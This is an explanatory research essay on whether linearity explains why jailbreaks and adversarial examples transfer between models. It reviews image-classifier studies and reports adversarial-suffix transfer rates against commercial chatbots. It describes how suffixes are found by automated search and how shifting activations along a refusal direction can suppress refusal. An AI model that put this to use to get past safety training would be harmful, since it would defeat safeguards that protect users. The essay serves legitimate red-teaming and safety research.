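# Does local linearity explain why jailbreaks transfer between language models?

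## What would a linear explanation of jailbreak transfer have to show?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Attackers usually build a jailbreak against one model, but some jailbreaks transfer, meaning they also work on other models, including models whose weights the attacker has never seen. Transfer needs explaining because the attacker didn't use the second model to build the jailbreak. The same question came up for image classifiers about a decade earlier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) answered that the networks respond almost linearly to changes in the input, and that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights.

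We can't assume the same answer works for language models, because people use "linear" to mean at least three different things here, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others.

### From text to refusal

A language model begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector of numbers for each token, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position in the text, drawing on that position and the ones before it. The vector that a token has reached at a given layer is its activation. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write one step of the process as

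hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the activation going into layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is whatever the layer adds. An activation is therefore a running total: the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The functions Fₗ are nonlinear, and a large model stacks dozens of them. From the last token's final activation the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

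Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Then, in post-training, they turn it into an assistant using example conversations and comparisons between better and worse replies. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A refusal is a continuation like any other, not the output of a separate module. Safety training gives it a high probability when the request looks harmful, and a jailbreak makes it improbable again.

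Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, list several ways to jailbreak a model: role-play, translation into a language with little training data, odd typography, and adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a request. The search runs on the source model, and any other model on which someone tries the suffix is a target model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, also count a suffix as transferring when it works on a different request to the same model. They score a suffix by its attack success rate, the share of requests for which a judge (in practice another language model) counts the reply as a successful jailbreak.

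### Gradients and straight-line predictions

The function f(x) = x² has an output of 9 at x = 3. Its gradient there, which measures how fast the output changes as the input changes, is 6. Multiplying the gradient by a change in the input gives a prediction of the change in output, called the first-order approximation. If x rises by 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.6 and the true rise is 0.61. If x rises by 2, the predicted rise is 12 and the true rise is 16. The second prediction is worse because the gradient increases from 6 to 10 as x goes from 3 to 5. This change in the gradient is called curvature. A straight line has no curvature, so its first-order approximation is exact at any distance.

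Whether a function counts as locally linear depends on the size of the step. Every smooth function is approximately linear over small enough steps, so a claim of local linearity is informative only if it covers steps as large as those an attack takes.

A language model's input is thousands of numbers. The gradient has one component for each of them, and the first-order approximation multiplies each component by the change in the corresponding number and adds up the results. The output has to be a single number, such as the log-probability that the reply opens with a refusal. This approximation is harder to apply to text than to images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, whereas swapping a token makes the input jump from one embedding to another. An adversarial suffix also adds many tokens at once.

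### Three claims under one name

The 2014 explanation depends on *local linearity in the input*, meaning that near a given input, the model's output changes almost in proportion to the change in the input. This property describes the whole function from embeddings to reply, not the steps in between.

*Linear encoding of refusal* means that the strength of refusal in a model is how far its activations lie along some direction. Researchers get a candidate, called the refusal direction, by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that claims of linear encoding are well defined only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset, so "refusal is linear" is shorthand for a claim about one model, layer and dataset.

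The claim also has stronger and weaker versions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing a feature linearly from reading it linearly. In their definition of linear storage, the activation is a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where each z is a feature's value and each a is that feature's fixed vector. A linear reading recovers z as a weighted sum of the activation's components, and it picks up interference whenever the weights for one feature overlap with the vectors of others. They prove that linear reading requires more dimensions. If k features are active at once, the number needed grows roughly with k², compared with k when the decoder may be nonlinear.

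A linear explanation must also show that shifting a model's activations along the proposed direction can stop it from refusing. A direction might predict refusal without controlling it, and only a direction that controls refusal can explain why a jailbreak works.

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah points out that the usual definition of a linear representation combines two separate claims, "features are one-dimensional" and "features behave linearly". A concept could fill a plane, or a space of several dimensions, and still combine with other concepts by addition and grow stronger by scaling. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same point. So a finding that refusal needs more than one direction would refute the one-direction claim but leave open whether the encoding is nonlinear.

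*Linear correspondence between models* is a claim about pairs of models. A direction found in one model means nothing in another as it stands. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain why: one can apply any invertible matrix to a model's activations at some layer, build the inverse into the following layers, and get a model with different activations that computes exactly the same function. The coordinates are arbitrary. To compare two models one needs a map between them, and the claim is that a linear one will do:

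h_B(x) ≈ M h_A(x) + b

for the activations of models A and B on the same text x, with one matrix M and one offset b for all texts. Bello and colleagues state this as a hypothesis about models that share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and training data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that the offset cancels when one maps a displacement, so M alone carries a direction from A to B.

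Representational similarity is a looser idea than a linear map, though it is often used in its place. The score that Angell and colleagues use measures how often the same prompts are nearest neighbours in both models. A gently curved map would score high because it mostly preserves neighbours, and a linear map could score low if it stretches some axes a great deal. A high score therefore makes a linear map plausible but does not establish one.

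### Why the claims are independent

A concept can be linear in a network's activations without being linear in its input. Suppose a small network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and detects whether exactly one of them is 1. It can compute z = (x₁ − x₂)² and write z times a fixed vector into its activations. The encoding is linear because the position along that vector is the answer. But when both inputs are 0, the gradient of z is zero, so the first-order approximation predicts that changing x₁ to 1 will leave z unchanged, when z actually goes from 0 to 1. Real networks can compute far more complex functions than this one. Garg and colleagues allow a feature to be any function of the text, and in their definition linearity concerns only how the activations store its value.

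A network's output can also be locally linear in its input when refusal is encoded as a ring rather than a direction. Suppose the input is two numbers, which the network passes on unchanged as its activation. Harmless requests lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and harmful ones lie evenly around a concentric circle of radius 2. Both groups have the same average, so the difference between the averages is zero and gives no refusal direction. Now suppose the network's refusal score is the distance from the centre. Starting at (2, 0), a step of 0.1 outward increases the score by 0.1, as the gradient predicts. A step of 0.1 sideways increases it by about 0.0025, close to the gradient's prediction of zero.

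If we rotate this network's activations and undo the rotation in the next layer, we get a second network whose activations are an exact linear function of the first's, yet neither network has a refusal direction. Conversely, two models might each store refusal along a direction but store everything else so differently that no linear map relates their activations.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a difference between attacks on the input and attacks on the activations that any linear explanation has to account for. If two networks compute the same function through different activations, every attack on the input transfers between them, however nonlinear the function is. But if a random rotation relates the two sets of activations, the added activation vector that does the most damage in one network is as likely to help as to harm in the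 other. The average size of its effect there is about √(2/πH) of the original, where H is the number of dimensions. For H = 4,096, that is a little over 1%.

The fact that text jailbreaks transfer does not alone support any of the three claims, because models that have learned similar functions, for whatever reason, will share some attacks. A linear explanation has to improve on this more general explanation by predicting which attacks transfer, between which models, and in which direction.

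### What each claim predicts

For local linearity in the input, the predictions come from a short derivation by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. An attacker who can make a change of size ε does best, to first order, by moving along the source model's gradient. Applying the first-order approximation to the target model then gives

effect on target ≈ ε × (size of the target's gradient) × (gradient alignment)

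where gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients at that input. The attacks that transfer should therefore be small changes, and their effects should add up: two token swaps together should do about what the two do separately. A role-play scenario that rewrites the whole prompt is outside the theory. If such rewrites transfer as readily as small edits do, something other than local linearity is responsible for at least those cases.

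If the linear explanation is right, jailbreaks should transfer better between models whose gradients are more closely aligned, whatever the models' architecture or origin. Gradients from two image classifiers are directly comparable because both models receive the same pixels, but language models have separate embedding spaces, so the cosine between their gradients is meaningless. One can instead compare the effects that each model's gradient predicts for the same token swaps, though this is straightforward only if the models share a vocabulary.

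In the formula, the cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so any asymmetry in transfer has to come from the size of the target's gradient. Models with large gradients should therefore be easy targets for every source. For example, if the cosine is 0.5, ε is 0.1, and the gradients of models A and B have sizes 2 and 6, an attack built on A moves B by 0.3, and one built on B moves A by 0.1.

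If refusal is encoded linearly, requests whose activations lie far along the refusal direction should be hard to jailbreak, and suffixes that push activations back along it should transfer more often. Ball and colleagues set out both predictions and also ask whether shifts at right angles to the refusal direction help an attack. If refusal depends on that direction alone, those shifts should make no difference, so a sizeable effect would count against this strict account. The form of the attack should not matter either, so a role-play and a meaningless suffix that produce the same push should work equally well.

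On its own, though, this claim is about a single model, so it doesn't explain why a suffix that produces a push in the source model should also produce one in the target. If the pushes are of similar size in both models, transfer should be asymmetric. Suppose both models refuse when an activation lies more than 3 units along the direction. If the first model places a harmful request at 8 and the second places it at 5, the first needs a push of at least 5 and the second needs a push of at least 2. Suffixes built on the first model should therefore work on the second more often than the reverse.

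Linear correspondence is the claim about pairs of models. Angell and colleagues reason that if jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents its input, two models that represent inputs alike will have the same flaws. Jailbreaks of every kind should then transfer better between two models when the linear map between their representations is more accurate. A refusal direction from one model should control refusal in the other if it is first transformed by the map, but should have almost no effect if it is copied unchanged.

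If the conditions in Bello and colleagues' hypothesis, a shared tokenizer and shared data, are what matters, two separate training runs on the same data should produce models that fall to nearly the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) designed a sharper test along these lines in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, comparing pairs of models that share a training run with pairs that share only the data.

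Linear correspondence predicts less about the direction of transfer. Similarity scores are usually symmetric, and a symmetric score cannot explain why jailbreaks transfer mostly one way. Fitted maps need not be symmetric. When models A and B have activations of different widths, the map from A to B has no inverse, and the wider model may carry information that the narrower one lacks.

Linear encoding and linear correspondence together yield the most demanding prediction. If the map holds for a request with and without a suffix, the offset cancels, and the shift that the suffix causes in the target's activations is M times the shift it causes in the source's. One could then calculate from the source's activations alone how far the suffix will push the target along its own refusal direction. This requires the map to hold for meaningless strings. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on neutral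 text, and Bello and colleagues limit their hypothesis to inputs with the same coverage as the training data, so adversarial suffixes are among the inputs where it is least safe to assume that the map holds.

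## How did linearity explain transfer between image classifiers, and did the explanation hold up?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found such examples very close to ordinary images. An example built on one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes the group's tentative explanation. The examples might be improbable pockets, spread densely through the space of images as the rational numbers are among the reals, and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks might make such pockets possible. But if two networks are both highly nonlinear, it is hard to see why their pockets should be in the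 same places, so this explanation makes transfer harder to understand.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started instead with a linear classifier, which has no curvature. It multiplies each pixel's brightness xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results, and chooses a class by whether the total is above or below a threshold. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 steps, so a change smaller than one step carries no information about the picture's content, and a classifier should ignore it.

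To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so

change in score = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however many pixels there are, but the change in the score grows with n. Changes that are individually negligible can therefore add up to a large one. They add up only because the attacker has matched every sign to a weight. With random signs most of the contributions cancel, and if the weights are all about the same size, the typical total is εm√n. For an image of 10,000 pixels, the matched signs are 100 times as effective as random ones.

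Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The corresponding attack on a network uses the gradient in place of the weights. It computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the network's error. If the network's output curved sharply over a step of that size, a single straight move would be a poor way to fool it.

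The attack worked well. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable to people. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a much larger network, classified a photograph.

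### Why an attack should carry over

So far this explains why one network is vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in two steps. They first argued that adversarial inputs fill broad regions instead of scattered pockets, because any change with a positive component along the gradient will fool the network if it is large enough. When they moved an image along one such direction, the maxout network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the network kept giving the wrong answer over a wide range of step sizes.

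They suggested that different networks share these regions because networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier has roughly the same weights whichever part of the data it is trained on, because learning algorithms generalise. An attack that lines up with one network's weights should therefore line up with another's and push both towards the same wrong class.

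An attack can transfer between linear classifiers even when their weights are only loosely similar. Suppose two linear classifiers of 10,000-pixel images each have a weight vector of length 1, and the cosine between the vectors is 0.3, which puts them about 73 degrees apart. An attacker who knows only the source model changes the image by a step of length 1 along that model's weight vector. This changes a typical pixel by 0.01, or two to three of the 256 brightness levels. The source's score moves by 1 and the target's by 0.3. A random step of the same length would typically move the target's score by about 0.01, which is 1 divided by the square root of 10,000.

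If the target's margin, the distance between its score for this image and the threshold, is 0.2, the attack transfers. With a cosine of 0.1, the target's score moves by only 0.1 and the attack fails, unless the attacker takes a step at least twice as long. Both models are perfectly linear in both cases, so linearity can't explain the difference. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so even modest alignment helps transfer a great deal, but some alignment is necessary.

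Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea of a shared linear classifier by comparing different models' mistakes. They built adversarial digits on a maxout network and tested two simpler models on them, softmax regression and an RBF network. Softmax regression computes a linear score for each class, while an RBF network's outputs depend on the distance between the input and stored points. Of the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression put 54.6% in the same wrong class and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arose because the models made mistakes at different rates. Among the examples that each simpler model also got wrong, softmax regression chose the maxout network's class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

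The hypothesis predicts the linear model's greater agreement. But there are nine wrong answers for each digit, so evenly spread random mistakes would agree about 11% of the time, and the RBF network's 54.3% is also far above that. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, noting that it matched softmax regression's class about equally often, at 53.6%. The agreement could also arise because some digits look alike. Any competent classifier that fails to recognise a damaged 4 may well choose 9. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of such resemblances from that of a shared linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded only that linear behaviour was a major cause, and said that it did not explain every mistake that carried over.

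"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gave better evidence that transfer was extensive, at least between networks of the same kind. The experiment combined the answers of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. This ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed against only one.

The linearity explanation fits larger networks less well. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2017 study by Yanpei Liu and colleagues, who worked with large models and a large dataset. Attacks meant to cause any mistake transferred easily, but attacks meant to produce one chosen wrong answer rarely produced that answer in another model. If all these networks closely resembled a single linear classifier, a change that pushed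 one network towards the chosen answer should have pushed the others towards it too.

### Is linearity enough to make a classifier vulnerable?

Tanay and Griffin objected to the derivation itself. When an image has more pixels, the attack changes the score by more, but the score also gets larger because it is a sum over the same pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio between the two stays constant. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at two resolutions, 28 by 28 and 200 by 200 pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the attack needed a total length of 4.6 at the low resolution and 31 at the high one. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no harder to see in images with fifty times as many pixels.

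This objection holds against part of the argument. High dimension still explains why a matched step has a much larger effect than random noise of the same size, and the factor of √n is unaffected. But high dimension doesn't explain why the matched step should be small compared with the real difference between a 3 and a 7.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, giving the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to bring an image to the threshold. To reverse the classification confidently, the attacker has to turn that half from black to white or white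 to black, and the image then belongs to the other class. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is artificial, but one example is enough to show that linear behaviour alone does not make a classifier vulnerable, and that the classifier must also give weight to differences that people disregard.

They proposed a way this could happen. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt towards a direction in which the images barely vary and still classify nearly all of them correctly. But the tilted boundary lies very close to the images, so a short step in that direction crosses it. In one of their calculations, where the variance along the tilt is a millionth of the variance across it, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the inputs.

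This mechanism works even with a flat boundary, but transfer then depends on whether two models' boundaries tilt the same way. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the steepest tilts came from weak regularisation, where regularisation is a penalty on complexity that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Models trained on different samples would fit different chance patterns, so those tilts would probably not match.

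Their last objection concerns the linear classifier that all networks supposedly resemble. The change that fools a linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s is visible and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the change that fools GoogLeNet looks like fine random noise. Some of this difference may come from the images, since the linear model was tested on a small digit dataset and GoogLeNet on a large collection of photographs. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt that attacks on a deep network work mainly because the network resembles a linear classifier.

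### How straight is the path to an adversarial example?

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is an exactly linear function of the input. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one region to another. They applied it to lines from test images to adversarial versions of those images made with the one-step gradient attack. If the networks were linear over the length of an attack, each line should have stayed inside one region.

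The lines crossed many regions, and usually more than lines of the same length in random directions did. For normally trained networks on one of the two datasets, the median ratio of the first count to the second was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Attack directions were therefore usually less linear than random ones. The difference is modest, but it counts against attributing attacks to linearity.

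Crossing many regions would not matter if the gradient were nearly the same in all of them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line. The average error was more than 250%. A first-order approximation from the original image therefore describes these networks poorly over the distance an attack covers.

The attack still works, even though it uses only that first gradient. The two findings are compatible because an attacker doesn't need an accurate prediction, only a score that moves far enough in the right direction over the whole step. A gradient with thousands of components can change greatly while its component along the step stays mostly positive. The result is therefore strong evidence against *local linearity in the input*, which requires the prediction to be accurate, but much weaker evidence against the claim that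 adversarial inputs lie in broad regions that a rough direction is enough to reach. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not measure transfer.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined those regions directly. For each of 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they looked for the shortest change that would bring the image to a boundary between classes, then the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and random mixtures of the directions usually reached a boundary at a similar distance. This is good evidence that the regions are broad rather than isolated pockets.

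Paiton and colleagues also measured how much the boundaries of these broad regions curve. A boundary between an ordinary image and an adversarial one curved more than a boundary between two ordinary images, and it curved more within the adversarial directions than within random ones. This agrees with what Sotoudeh and Thakur found by a different method seven years earlier.

Both groups also found that adversarial training, in which a developer adds correctly labelled attacked images to the training data, makes networks more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the same change in input crossed up to five times fewer regions in networks hardened in this and similar ways, and Paiton and colleagues found that hardened networks had flatter boundaries. This is the opposite of what one would expect if too much linearity made networks vulnerable. But a network can be very linear and still hard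 to attack if its slope is gentle, because even a well-chosen change in input then barely changes the output.

### Do more linear models produce attacks that transfer better?

None of these measurements of shape involved a second model. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether linearity affects transfer by making the source model more linear and leaving the target models unchanged. They removed the ReLUs from the later layers of a standard 19-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. This reduced its accuracy, so they retrained it briefly. Attacks built on the altered network transferred better than those built on the original, but the advantage shrank when they retrained for longer.

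They then avoided damaging the network by omitting the later ReLUs only when working backwards through the layers to compute the gradient. The source still computes its answer with every ReLU in place. With each pixel's change limited to 0.03, this method raised the average success rate on five other CIFAR-10 networks from 51.5% to 78.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it raised the average from 22.2% to 46.2%. The ordinary attack already fooled the CIFAR-10 source more than 99.9% of the time, so the gain there came from finding directions that other networks shared rather than from fooling the source more often.

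This is the best evidence for the 2014 explanation, and it comes from networks far larger than Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers. But Guo and colleagues also tested two rival methods, which disturb the source's intermediate layers instead of straightening its gradient. On CIFAR-10 these reached 73.9% and 73.5%, most of the same improvement. Guo and colleagues suggest that the rivals may also work because of linearity, but it is equally plausible that all three methods work by keeping an attack from relying on the peculiarities of one network.

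Linearising the source model too much also weakened some attacks. Deleting the ReLUs without retraining the model cut the success rate of a one-step attack on one target from 39.5% to 28.7%, although it raised the success rate of a many-step attack on the same target from 64.3% to 76.7%. Guo and colleagues argue that a source that has become bad at classifying images has gradients unlike those of the targets. If so, extra linearity helps only while the source's gradients still point in roughly the same direction as the targets'.

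Demontis and colleagues, whose first-order formula appeared in the previous section, reached a similar conclusion by varying the complexity of the models. They trained several types of classifier, including linear models and small neural networks, to distinguish 8s from 9s. They used a strongly regularised and a weakly regularised version of each type, and trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks built on the simpler, smoother sources transferred better on average, even when the sources had only a fifth of their training data.

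The likely reason is that a complex model's error surface has bumps and dips that depend on its training sample. An attack on such a model tends to stop at a nearby bump that other models may not have, while an attack on a smooth model has to follow the broad trend, which other models are more likely to share. Attacks on smooth models also needed larger changes to the image, as one would expect if there were no nearby bumps to exploit. Smoothness can therefore improve transfer even if the target is not linear.

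Demontis and colleagues also tested the formula's main prediction. Across pairs of models, they found a statistically significant correlation between the cosine of the two gradients and how much damage a transferred attack did relative to a direct attack on the target. They found the same pattern when they attacked detectors of malicious Android apps, where the inputs are lists of yes-or-no features instead of pixels.

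The size of the target's gradient was a less general guide to its vulnerability. Classifiers with larger gradients were easier to fool than others of the same type, but this pattern did not hold across types. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all and was not the most vulnerable. The prediction that models with large gradients are easy targets for every source should therefore be limited to comparisons between targets of the same type.

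Even so, differences between targets help to explain why transfer is not symmetric. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, note that researchers had moved away from attributing transfer to similar boundaries alone, partly because success rates change when the source and target swap roles. In Goodfellow and colleagues' results, an adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 19.6% of the attacks built on an ordinary one, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the attacks built on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network may respond less to a step in the shared direction.

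Some targets, such as random forests, have no useful gradient. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether a pixel is brighter than some value. Its output jumps when the result of a test changes and is constant otherwise, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the first-order approximation predicts that a small attack will do nothing. Yet Demontis and colleagues fooled random forests on digits with small changes computed on most of their other models. In one tree, they found a test that separated 8s from 9s by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware task, where an attack changed only a few features, the forests were much harder to fool. Transfer evidently doesn't require local linearity in the target, but without it the outcome depends on the details of the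 target.

Local linearity in the source network is not sufficient for transfer either. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried an attack that searched only the region around a digit where the source network was exactly linear. It found adversarial examples for 93% of the test images, but only 17% of those examples transferred to a second network, compared with 95% for the ordinary, unrestricted gradient attack. The restricted attack may have done badly partly because it only needed to get just past the source's decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks tend to transfer better when they make the source more confident in its wrong answer. But if exact linearity around the input were the main cause of transfer, this attack's examples should have been among the most transferable.

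### What the models have in common

Tramèr and colleagues were mainly interested in how much the regions of inputs that fool two networks overlap. They used the fact that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, which allows 44 directions when α = 0.15. An attacker who can succeed with directions only weakly aligned with the gradient therefore has many to choose from, and each additional one makes it more likely that two models have some in common.

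The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions comes from one pair of simple networks on an easy task, recognizing digits. In that pair, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the source, and about 25 of them also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are more common in vision, shared far fewer directions. The source had about 15, of which only about 2 transferred, although a single gradient attack still transferred 68% of the time.

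They also measured how far apart two models' boundaries were. In the direction of an attack, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from a second network's boundary, so an attack of length 5 went well past both. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close in other directions, including random ones and the direction from one digit towards a real example of another. The 2014 explanation doesn't require this much similarity. It looks as if the models had learned roughly the same division of the space around the data.

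Katzir and Elovici trained 100 digit classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They then used one further network to build 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images, and recorded what share of the 100 classifiers each example fooled. The standard deviation of that share was 0.02 among examples made from the same image and 0.18 across all examples, so transfer depended much more on the starting image than on the change made to it. In terms of the earlier calculation with two linear classifiers, some images probably have small margins in nearly every network, and almost any reasonable attack on them will transfer.

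Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the data could explain this agreement between models by building an attack from the data alone, without any source model. They took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7 and shifted every image by a fixed distance along the difference between them. (The refusal direction is computed the same way from a language model's activations.) A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%, and a simple neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network lost less accuracy, falling from 99.9% to 76%. Shifting images along this direction is bound to hurt a linear classifier, and the nonlinear models had learned to rely on the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the attack must work to some extent on any model whose internal features sufficiently preserve the direction between the two averages.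 The convolutional network did not meet this condition.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known explanation based on data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the correct label but that people can't see and small changes can reverse. Training a classifier only for accuracy encourages it to use them. Ilyas and colleagues extracted these features from adversarial images and found that they were enough on their own to train a classifier that worked on ordinary images. This account explains transfer without assuming anything about the shape of the networks. Different architectures learn the same features because those features are in the data and are useful, so an attack that reverses one misleads every model that relies on it.

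*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the finding, reports that several research groups set out to challenge it in the journal *Distill* but instead reproduced and extended it. However, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues later tested whether non-robust features remained useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They found these features much less useful there than ordinary ones, and concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts specific to one training method than to general facts about images. If so, models trained by the same method on the same data should share these weaknesses most.

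Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the cosine calculation, because when two models rely on the same fragile pattern, the parts of their gradients due to that pattern will tend to align. But it replaces the assumption that networks share weights because they all resemble a linear classifier, since the pattern they share could just as well be highly nonlinear.

In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues separated the two ideas. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks on one transferred to the other, even though the quadratic model is nonlinear. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Neither pixel is informative by itself, so a linear model can't use the pair, but a quadratic model can multiply the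 two values and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool. The usual gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing signs at the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model.

The quadratic model belonged to the same nonlinear family both times, but transfer disappeared when it no longer relied on the same evidence as the linear model. For image classifiers, then, alignment between models explains more of transfer than linearity does. Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that models trained on the same task learn similar functions, and so have similar weaknesses, has lasted, while their linearity explanation has not. Near-linearity does make those weaknesses easy to find with one gradient, and using a smoother source model seems to find the shared ones more reliably. But two perfectly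 linear models with perpendicular weights would share no attacks except by accident, and models with quite different shapes share many if they have learned to depend on the same evidence.

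## How often do jailbreaks transfer between language models?

Published rates of jailbreak transfer range from zero to nearly 100%. They vary partly because models and attacks differ, and partly because researchers count successes differently.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known transfer rates in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the first paper to show that automatically built suffixes can work across many chatbots. They used 25 harmful requests to search for suffixes on Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, and in one run they added a second open model, Guanaco. They then attached the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent these to five commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered.

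| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The suffixes also worked nearly every time on several open models not used in the search, but much less often on another, ChatGLM-6B.

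Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was an easy target because Vicuna had been trained on its answers, which made Vicuna something like a copy. This can't fully explain the transfer, because the Vicuna suffixes did about as well on PaLM 2, whose answers were not used to train Vicuna. However, PaLM 2 had more chances to fail, because it gave eight replies to each prompt while the other commercial models gave one, and a single harmful reply counted as a success. The low success rates for Claude 2 are also hard to interpret, because its chat interface seems to have filtered some requests before they reached the model.

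Searching for longer did not always improve transfer. The suffixes kept improving on the source models by the measure the search optimized, but their success on the commercial models rose for about half of the run and then began to fall. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, in which the search had started to exploit peculiarities of the source models. Demontis and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why attacks built on complex image classifiers transferred poorly.

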